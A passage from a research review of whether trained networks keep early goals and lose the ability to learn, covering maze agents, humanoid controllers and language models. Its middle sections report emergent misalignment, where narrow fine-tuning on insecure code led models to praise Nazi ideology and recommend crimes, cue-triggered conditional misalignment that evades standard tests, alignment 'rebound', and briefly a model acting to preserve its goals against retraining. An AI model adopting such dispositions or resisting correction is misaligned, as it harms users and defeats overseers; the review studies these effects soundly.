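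More recent agents learn a family of policies in advance. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to control a humanoid robot. The policy takes a list of numbers z as an extra input. Each z stands for a reward φ(s) · z, and the policy learns to do well on that reward when given that z. The totals also depend on z, so when the agent evaluates the corridor, it can assume it will turn toward blue at the end.

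To give the robot a new reward, one takes stored states s_i, computes the reward r(s_i) for each, and averages:

z = (1/N) Σ r(s_i) B(s_i)

B(s) is the network's previously learned description of the state s. This calculation replaces retraining and changes none of the network's weights. Li and colleagues used it both in simulation and on a real robot. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulated version, in which the humanoid was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks.

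According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), if a weighted sum of the features can express the new reward exactly, regression recovers it and the resulting policy is optimal. This result assumes ideal training, in which the policy for every z is the best one.

Rewards outside that range don't necessarily require new weights either. The features in *BFM-Zero* describe the robot's own height, pose and movement, so no z can represent a reward that depends on whether a shutter is open. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got the frozen controller to lift a shutter and pass under it in simulation. The controller also climbed over a hurdle and pushed open a door while holding a cube.

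The method searches for suitable values of the policy's input, z. It proposes a change in the robot's joint positions and uses the derivative of the policy to find a change in z that would roughly produce it. It then simulates the result and keeps the proposals that come closest to a desired physical effect, such as raising the shutter. Across ten runs, this completed more of each humanoid task than searching over joint positions alone or over z alone, which never raised the shutter.

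The frozen network's skills could therefore help produce outcomes that its own reward features could not represent. But the search selected those outcomes, and it could check its progress using the simulator's full state. The network and the search together pursued the open shutter, which the network alone would not have done.

These robots are good evidence that a network can pursue many goals without further learning, but weaker evidence about agents in general, because they were trained from the start to take the goal as an input. An agent trained only to seek red objects has no such input to change.

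### Looking for the goal in ordinary networks

In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) tested how well features learned for one goal work for another. They trained DQN agents to reach a particular square in a maze, then froze the layers that compute the features. They put an untrained value network on top of these layers and trained it for each of the 173 possible goal squares. For comparison, they trained complete networks from scratch.

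When the new part was a linear head, as in the two-feature example, none of the frozen features led to faster learning than training from scratch. When the new part had two hidden layers of 64 units, many of them did. Many ReLU features transferred well to goal squares that were easily reached from the old goal, but did significantly worse than training from scratch on the least similar squares. Features from an activation function that keeps only a few features active at a time worked about equally well for near and distant goals.

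Features can thus be skewed toward the goal the network learned them for, and reweighting them may not be enough to learn a new one. But a slow start on a distant goal doesn't mean that the old goal persisted. Wang and colleagues had discarded the old value network, so the agents began the new training with no learned preference for the old square.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed an agent's destination without any training. The agent, from Langosco and colleagues, was a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Distances within the maze helped predict which it would do, with 82.4 percent accuracy compared with 71.4 percent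 for always guessing the cheese, so Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context.

About halfway through the network, researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activity tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to a coarse map of the maze. To test whether the channels mattered, they replaced the activity of all 11 with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place.

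They then raised just one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for locations away from the route to the top right corner. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the path to the chosen square. The score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step path without error only about 1 percent of the time, although it might still arrive after some wrong moves. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

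Such an edit probably doesn't change the agent's goal. An agent that goes where its internal map wrongly shows cheese may still have cheese as its goal, and the edit has changed something closer to a belief. Another of their edits comes closer to changing the goal. For each maze, they recorded how the activations differed between that maze and an altered copy whose top right extended higher, and added the difference to the agent's activations in the same maze. The agent became more likely to choose the top right corner over the cheese. Subtracting the same difference did not make it less likely to go there, so the edit did not simply control how much the agent valued the corner. All these edits last only as long as someone keeps applying them.

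A different researcher looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent had about 5 million parameters and had trained with PPO for 1 billion steps. The researcher trained linear probes to read candidate goals from the agent's activations. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often made the next sensible aim obvious. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

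Changing the weights was more successful. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one that paid only for killing cows, and then copied some of their weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned copies on the new rewards. An agent's behavior can therefore shift toward a new reward while at least 99 percent of its weights stay the same.

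The researcher cautions that these weights may control reflexes tied to particular goals. Copying the weights for gathering coal may only strengthen the agent's existing responses to nearby coal, without producing any long-term planning to get it. Most of the rewards were also for things already useful in the normal game, so it is unclear whether the method could give the agent an arbitrary goal. Even a small change in the weights may be hard to find. The researcher located these weights by fine-tuning an agent that could evidently still learn, and a network with plasticity loss might not reach the same change through its own updates.

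### Features that a classifier has but does not rely on

Image classifiers have no goals in the sense used here, but they provide the clearest evidence that a network can contain features that hardly affect its outputs. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95 percent of the training images, waterbirds appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The networks relied heavily on the background and often misclassified birds shown against the other background.

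Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent because the background no longer helped as much.

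In a more extreme version, each class of bird always appeared on the same type of background in the training images. The network's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 38.4 percent. But when the test images showed the same birds on plain gray, its accuracy in the worse of the two classes was 94 percent, without retraining. The network already had information about the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

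These networks had already trained on a large general image collection, which may be where they got their bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights, on images that paired an easy digit with something harder to recognize. When the easy digit always indicated the right answer during training, the networks relied on it completely and got every image wrong in at least one group of mismatched images. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but was much less successful if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

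Retraining the last layer also changes some preferences only partly. Standard classifiers tend to go by an object's texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 percent.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later found, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, that the gains from retraining the last layer come mainly from a better balance of examples in the retraining data. When that data was as imbalanced as the original data, retraining the last layer brought no improvement. For a maze agent, the equivalent of better-balanced data would be mazes where red and blue are in different places and only blue earns reward. If the agent mostly meets situations in which its old preference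 still earns reward, a new head will probably relearn that preference.

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last hidden layer on new kinds of data. Researchers measure feature rank at the last hidden layer. Even if that layer has collapsed, earlier layers may still contain information needed for a new goal, although a new head would have to connect to them to use it.

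### When the features learn badly

Most of these methods leave the features alone, so they show what a network could do even if its features could no longer learn. The remaining problem for a linear head is comparatively easy. With squared error, a small step α changes the weights by

w ← w + α (target − w · φ) φ

Each weight in the head changes in proportion to its own feature. Training the head doesn't require gradients to pass through the earlier layers, and when the features and targets are fixed, the error has no local minimum where the head could get stuck.

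In a simplified version of the maze agent, touching an object ends the episode, and the object's value is its reward. The red feature is 1 at the red object, the blue feature is 1 at the blue one, and each is zero elsewhere. The agent starts with weights (1, 0), and the new training gives a reward of 0 for red and 1 for blue. With α = 0.5, one visit to each object makes the weights (0.5, 0.5), and a second visit to each makes them (0.25, 0.75), so the agent now prefers blue.

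Now suppose the blue feature has faded to a tenth of its strength. The estimated value of blue then grows by about 0.005 per visit and takes about 138 visits to get halfway to the correct value. This network would do badly on a short target-fitting test. Yet the agent's preference changes after six visits to each object, because by then the estimated value of red has fallen to 0.016 and that of blue has risen to 0.030. The agent's choice depends only on which estimate is higher, so it can change long before the estimates are accurate.

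If the blue feature is exactly zero, the head can't learn anything about blue, and red's value approaches zero but never falls below blue's. The agent would also never make those six visits without exploring. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that poor learning in the features need not prevent a change of goal, as long as the features still distinguish the relevant outcomes and the head can still learn.

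None of these studies showed that its networks had lost plasticity. Freezing healthy features reproduces the lack of further learning, but not the dormant units and collapsed ranks that often accompany plasticity loss. Those may remove distinctions that a new goal depends on.

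## Language models: changed dispositions, retained skills

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on far fewer examples, so that it answers questions as a helpful assistant. The resulting model has skills, such as programming, and dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A disposition is less than a goal, because a model can tend to give bad advice without competently bringing anything about. Still, training that changed a model's dispositions but preserved its skills would resemble redirecting the maze agent without damaging its ability to navigate.

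### Narrow training, broad change

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. On new requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

It also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, and some praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

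The same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the training data asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent that the answers imply.

They describe the resulting behavior as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. A model that calls for enslaving humans in one answer and gives reckless medical advice in the next may not be working toward anything. The experiment therefore demonstrates a broad change of disposition, but showing a change of goal would take further tests.

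Coherent answers are weak evidence that the model kept its skills. An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives better evidence. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then added a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the model before fine-tuning, to the fine-tuned model's activations. The honesty score rose to 74.6 or 79.4 percent, depending on the method. Since this steering changes no weights, the fine-tuned model must have retained the ability to answer honestly. The share of misaligned answers fell only to between 20 and 25 percent, so a lack of honesty was at most part of what had changed.

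### How little the weights have to change

Researchers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weight matrices frozen and learning a small addition to them. The smallest such addition has rank 1. It turns a matrix W into

W′ = W + b aᵀ, so that W′x = Wx + (a · x) b

where a and b are lists of numbers and x is the layer's input. For any input, the addition moves the output along the single direction b, by an amount that depends on a · x. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, but the addition has only 10,000 numbers to learn. This is a different kind of small change from the weight transplants in the Craftax agent, which altered few weights but could alter them in any way.

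Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 addition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest change Turner's group used was an addition to just one of a model's matrices. Turner's group also found that models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining 99 percent coherent.

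Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offer an explanation for why so little is enough. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each active only some of the time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each. A "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

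On this account, the model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and harmful fine-tuning amplifies some of them. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could produce emergent misalignment in a reasoning model. Because a reward carries far less information than a full example answer, they suggest that the training may draw on something the model already represents.

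Later studies mostly support this account:

- *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates of about 17 to 35 percent in other models. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, but features for manipulation and role-play grew stronger in every model, while those for refusals and the assistant's identity weakened.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be from its activations before the harmful training.
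- *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the harmful task without the broader change, but that the broad solution is more stable and efficient.

If such changes mainly amplify existing features, they might still occur in a network that has trouble forming new ones. This is an inference, because these studies did not show that their models had lost plasticity. The same reasoning applies to the maze agent, whose head could reverse its preference using features that no longer learned.

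### Reversal, and what it can leave behind

Wang and colleagues also tried to undo the change by taking the GPT-4o trained on 6,000 insecure programs and training it further on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 times four is 140.) Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned. A model that had lost the ability to answer properly would be unlikely to regain it from so few examples on a different subject, so this is further evidence that the skills had survived.

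The reversal was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviors remained above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't imply that light fine-tuning can fix other kinds of misalignment.

A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in particular contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined several ways of preventing or removing the effect. They asked the resulting models the standard questions, and then the same or similar questions with some feature of the harmful training data, such as its format or subject. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

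| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% harmful recipes on one subject mixed with 80% harmless ones | GPT-4o | 0% | Up to 8.7% in three reported questions |
| Insecure code presented as legitimately requested | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

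The third row qualifies the earlier finding that a legitimate request prevents emergent misalignment. A related remedy adds an instruction during training so that the bad behavior looks requested. Later, that instruction and some harmless ones that resembled it brought out the misaligned behavior.

The effect in the last row is small. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41 percent is about ten answers, mostly to two of the questions. Retraining afterward removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue, whereas mixing good and bad examples left much of it.

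None of this requires a loss of plasticity. If the harmful answers in training always involve code and the good ones are always ordinary chat, the model can fit both by behaving differently in each context. Training on good chat answers then does little to change how it responds to requests for code. Testing whether a disposition has survived retraining therefore requires evaluating the model in the contexts where it learned that disposition. Testing whether the disposition resists retraining also requires retraining the model in those contexts.

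### Models that slip back

Other work seems to show that language models resist changes to their dispositions. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report two effects, resistance and rebound.

To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers was easier, with a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

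This experiment measured one form of learning ability, how well a model fits given answers. But the two directions used different answers, and those from the earlier copies may have been easier to predict. Training a third model on both sets would have checked this. All the saved copies came from a single round of fine-tuning, so "going back" meant returning to a slightly less fine-tuned model rather than to the pretrained one.

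Ji and colleagues studied rebound, which concerns a model's disposition. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, then trained them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. They scored the models' responses for sentiment or safety. The more positive or safe examples a model had seen, the faster its score fell at first, and the decline then leveled off. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

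To explain this, Ji and colleagues compare datasets to springs in a row, with larger datasets acting as stiffer springs:

|D_pretraining| · Δ_pretraining ≈ |D_alignment| · Δ_alignment

Here |D| is a dataset's size and Δ is how far further training moves the model from that dataset's distribution. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model would move 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model trained on all the data together, but real models train on the datasets one after another. The opposite examples also taught the bad behavior directly, so some of the fall may be new learning rather than a return to earlier behavior.

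In either case, rebound is poor evidence for plasticity loss. A network that had trouble fitting new targets should also be slow to learn the opposite behavior, but these models changed within a few hundred examples. Their alignment was fragile because they could still learn. GPT-4o's quick recovery after harmful training may be a similar return to earlier behavior, although the good behavior it returned to came largely from post-training.

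### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe a more direct candidate for plasticity loss. They fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3 percent lower than the other copy on following instructions and about 2 percent lower on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

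The instruction score partly measures learning ability, because the fine-tuning taught the models to follow instructions. The other tests measured how well older skills survived, and none measured a disposition. When the researchers taught the models to handle images, more pretraining kept improving the new skill but did more damage to some old ones. They did not see the overall decline in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

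Springer and colleagues traced the problem to increasing sensitivity. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that it worsened text prediction more the longer a model had trained. Smaller fine-tuning steps could protect the old skills, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well. Heavy pretraining therefore made these models easy to disturb, which is nearly the opposite of fixing their behavior.

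Researchers disagree about whether to call this plasticity loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) describe such models as "shifted towards plasticity" because the models take up new features and lose old ones more readily. The paper links this shift to sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss curves around the current weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in pretraining, which lets the model settle in sharper regions. Fine-tuning from those regions causes more forgetting.

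*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* instead counts the OLMo result as plasticity loss, and tests learning ability directly. Its models, with 5 to 314 million parameters outside their token tables, trained on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its error fell. Learning Vietnamese first tended to get easier in the larger models, then harder in all of them. The turning point came later in larger models:

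T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. For 1 billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, not far from where OLMo-1B started to get worse. For 7 billion, it gives about 9 trillion. Springer and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion, so if the formula holds that far beyond the models it came from, some released models may already be past their turning point.

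A model whose plasticity has begun to decline can still learn a great deal. Until it had seen 320 billion tokens, the 27-million-parameter model still learned Vietnamese better than it had after its first cycle. *FIRE* reports something similar for language models that continued pretraining on new data. Longer initial pretraining made the second phase go worse, but resetting all the weights made it worse still. Klein and colleagues' formula would give a negative plasticity loss for that experiment, because the trained models learned the new data better than a fresh network, even though they learned it less well than their own earlier copies.

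These studies tested models on languages, general text and standard skills. Slower learning of Vietnamese is weak evidence about how hard it is to change what a model refuses to do, especially if that change mostly uses features the model already has.

### The lock-in phase hypothesis

The lock-in hypothesis of Amaral and Aschheim is more directly about dispositions and goals, which they expect to stabilize together with a model's internal representations. They define a model as locked in when it meets four conditions:

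1. Its answers stay the same when users rephrase a request or try to steer it.
2. It relies on internal features that change little under small fine-tuning updates.
3. In models that divide work among specialized subnetworks, similar inputs consistently go to the same ones.
4. Reversing its core refusals takes large changes to the weights or damages its abilities.

Their main behavioral measure is "refusal elasticity", although a higher score means a steadier model:

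RE = 1 − 2 · average of |p_s − p̄|

Here p_s is the probability that the model refuses under steering prompt s, and p̄ is the average over all the prompts. If four prompts give refusal probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, each probability differs from the average by 0.1, and the score is 0.8. A model that always refuses and a model that never refuses both score 1, because their refusal probabilities don't vary between prompts. Retraining could turn one into the other without changing the score, so we can't conclude from a steady score that a model kept the same disposition.

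Amaral and Aschheim propose other measures that would test the hypothesis more directly. One is the share of internal features that change identity after a little fine-tuning. Another is the least fine-tuning that reverses a refusal, measured by how far the model's output probabilities have to shift. But in their reported experiments, they measured only refusal elasticity, how closely the model's activations matched the "Cautious Scientist" persona, and accuracy on a set of science questions.

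Those results give little support to the idea that behavior and representations settle together. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, refusal elasticity rose from about 17 to more than 80 percent while the match with the persona hardly changed. If the steady match is a sign of stable representations, they were stable before the behavior was. The model also added more disclaimers when its score was highest, which Amaral and Aschheim say may account for part of the rise. In the smallest model, refusals peaked, collapsed and partly recovered. The largest model had only five saved copies to compare.

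The paper connects declining plasticity to steady refusals by analogy with human development. It doesn't measure goals separately from refusals or infer fixed goals from a measured loss of learning ability. Amaral and Aschheim acknowledge that their notion of lock-in is functional and may apply only to particular domains.

Emergent misalignment doesn't refute the hypothesis, since its proponents regard present models as still highly steerable. A better test would be whether reversing a settled refusal takes more and more fine-tuning and increasingly damages the model's reasoning, as they predict. Researchers would also have to teach the same model an unrelated behavior that requires a similar shift in its outputs. If that had become equally difficult, the cause could be a general loss of plasticity. If only the refusal had become hard to reverse, the cause would be more specific, such as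 the model acting to preserve its goals during training.

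## Early goals that persist through later training

The most direct evidence on whether an early goal survives later training comes from Brown and Young's maze agents, which kept preferences from their first stage of training. This may be because their networks had become worse at learning, but early preferences also persist in Brown and Young's simple mathematical model of the agents, in which the learner never loses plasticity.

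### Measuring what an agent prefers

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20 percent chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a picture and earns a reward for reaching an object. During training, the object is a black, red or blue cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Each stage of training is 3 million steps of PPO with a single goal, such as a red cross. Some agents train for only one stage, while others keep their weights and train for a second stage with a different goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents. Brown and Young used 298 for their model, including agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal.

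The tests add a new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That makes 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent for 100 episodes on every pair and counted how often it reached the first object, the second or neither.

They turned these counts into Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rate players. Each object has a score V for a given agent, and

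P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads B by 400 points, the agent picks A ten times as often as B. Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor, with a score fixed at zero. In a made-up example, an agent reaches a red cross in 60 episodes, a blue ring in 30 and neither in 10. The cross beats the ring 60 to 30 and "neither" 60 to 10, and the ring beats "neither" 30 to 10. Most objects had negative scores because the agents typically didn't go for objects unlike the ones they had trained on.

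A single scale can describe an agent's preferences only if its choices are consistent. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check for consistency, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly stable across new mazes. The tests also made the agents choose between candidate goals, which is necessary to support a claim about goals.

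Brown and Young measure how much an agent values a feature, such as red, by averaging its scores over objects with that feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and valued diamonds only weakly. Both agents had learned to reach the object they were rewarded for, but they had learned different goals because some features are more salient to the network than others. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the least.

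### What remains of the first goal

One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, which Brown and Young call value persistence. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences.

To check that the effect was general, they compared agents whose training differed in one feature of the first goal. To test blue, for example, they could compare an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross with one trained first on a black diamond and then on a red cross. Features that appeared only in the first goal ended up with much higher values than in the comparison agents, whether or not the two goals shared their other feature.

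When the goals did share a feature, agents also came to value that feature more, and the new feature less, than they would have after the second stage alone, on average across all such pairs of goals. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young call these effects value strengthening and value inhibition.

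The second stage thus tended to add to what an agent pursued instead of replacing it. Agents trained on a wider range of features pursued more kinds of object in the tests.

Value inhibition looks most like plasticity loss, since the agent learns less about the new feature than a fresh agent would. But the agent may also have less to learn. If it already goes to red things, it will reach a red cross without paying attention to its shape.

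### The smallest change that earns the reward

Brown and Young's model makes this idea precise. It describes an agent by a short list of feature values instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent goes to it with probability

Π = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

In the simplest version, all features are equally salient. Training then adjusts their values to increase

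J = Π + τ h(Π), where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π)

The first term is the chance of earning the reward. The second is a bonus for randomness, and τ sets its size. Without the bonus, values would grow forever.

Differentiating J with respect to Π gives 1 + τ log((1 − Π)/Π). Since (1 − Π)/Π equals e^(−v), this simplifies to 1 − τv. The derivative of Π with respect to v is Π(1 − Π). For each feature that the goal has, the gradient is therefore

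(1 − τv) Π(1 − Π)

and for every other feature it is zero. Training stops when v reaches 1/τ. The goal's two features have the same gradient, so each of them makes up half of the shortfall:

new value = old value + (1/τ − v) / 2

At each stage, the agent makes the smallest change to its feature values that gives the current goal a value of 1/τ, which is enough for the new task. Geometrically, this is a projection onto the set of feature values that meet that condition.

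Suppose the target 1/τ is 4 and all values start at zero. An agent that values its goal at 4 goes to it 98 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when one agent trains on a red cross and then a black cross, and another trains only on the black cross:

| Training so far | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

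At the start of the second stage, the first agent already values the black cross at 2 because it values crosses. This is 2 below the target, so the values of cross and black each rise by 1. The value of red stays at 2 because nothing red appears in the second stage, so its gradient is zero.

The table shows all three effects. The first agent still values red at 2, while the second, trained only on the black cross, values it at 0. The first also values the shared cross feature more (3 instead of 2) and black less (1 instead of 2). Both agents value the black cross at 4, so the first has learned the new task as well as the second.

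The agent still prefers its old goal. It values a red cross at 3 + 2 = 5 and a black cross at 4. If a maze contains both, then in the model, the agent chooses between them in proportion to e^v, where v is the value of each cross, with a weight of 1 for reaching neither. It goes to the red cross about 73 percent of the time and to the black cross about 27 percent.

### How large the effects are

The full model drops the assumption that all features are equally salient. It uses a matrix M, whose entry M_ij measures how strongly training on feature j moves the value of feature i. If u is the list of feature values and φ marks the goal's two features with ones, the update becomes

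u_new = u + Mφ (1/τ − φ · u) / (φ · Mφ)

When M is the identity matrix, this is the rule from the example. In the fitted M, the diagonal entries are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Some off-diagonal entries are negative, so training on one feature can also make the agent value another less. The fitted target 1/τ is about 1.4, and at that value an agent goes to a lone goal about 81 percent of the time. All features start with slightly negative values.

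Putting the fitted parameters into this formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effects. The table shows the resulting choices between a red cross and the object from the first stage, next to those of an agent that trained only on the red cross:

| Training | Other object in the maze | Goes to other object | Goes to red cross | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | Blue diamond | 3% | 78% | 19% |
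| Blue diamond, then red cross | Blue diamond | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| Red cross only | Red diamond | 7% | 75% | 18% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | Red diamond | 55% | 36% | 9% |

The first goal still has a large effect in both cases, but it outweighs the second only when the two goals share a feature. In the last row, the agent's value for crosses is only 0.28 and its value for red is 1.15. After training on the red cross alone, those values are 1.63 and −0.19.

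These percentages are the model's estimates, and the real agents' choices will differ from them. For any one agent and pair of objects, the model's probabilities are off by about 20 percentage points on average. It identifies the preferred object in about 88 percent of clear cases, or 79 percent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

### Had the agents lost plasticity?

The model does not include plasticity loss. Its values are as easy to change in the second stage as in the first, and it reaches the target every time. Persistence, strengthening and inhibition can therefore occur without plasticity loss. The real agents might have lost some plasticity, though, which could have added to the effects.

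Brown and Young consider their findings consistent with plasticity loss, but they did not count dormant units, compute feature rank or run target-fitting tests. They could have done all three, since their network has ReLUs and a last hidden layer of 512 units. Plasticity loss still can't be ruled out, because Juliani and Ash found it in PPO agents under several kinds of change in the environment.

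The training curves suggest that any plasticity loss was not severe. In the examples Brown and Young show, the reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered rapidly. Sometimes it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Rapid recovery is only indirect evidence, because an agent that can reuse most of what it knows may recover quickly even if its network has become worse at learning something entirely new.

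Reversing the order of the two stages provides a better test. If the first stage had damaged the network's general ability to learn, the second goal should be at a disadvantage whatever its features are. Brown and Young compared pairs of agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. When the goals shared a feature, the order could matter a great deal. For example, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it was in the second goal instead of the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

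The projection model with equal salience predicts this pattern. If an agent trains on a red cross and a black ring, all four features end at 2 in either order. If it trains on a red cross and then a black cross, red ends at 2 and black at 1, and starting with the black cross reverses these values. A general loss of plasticity would not by itself explain why order matters only when the goals overlap, though it might still have had an effect too small to show up in these averages.

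Brown and Young's comparison of models also suggests that order plays a limited role. They fitted several alternatives to the agents' choices, including one that treats both stages as if they had happened at the same time and one that considers only the last stage. The table gives the average distance between predicted and observed choices (the KL divergence, where zero is perfect). In the last column, they fitted each model to agents with one stage of training and then used it to predict those with two:

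| Model | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so the first goal matters. Leaving out only the order barely changes the overall fit, but makes a modest difference in the harder test. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a relatively small part of the variation in preferences, though they add that their model may not fully capture its effects. On this evidence, an early goal persists mostly because the agent trained on it at some point, and less because it came first.

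### Gradient starvation

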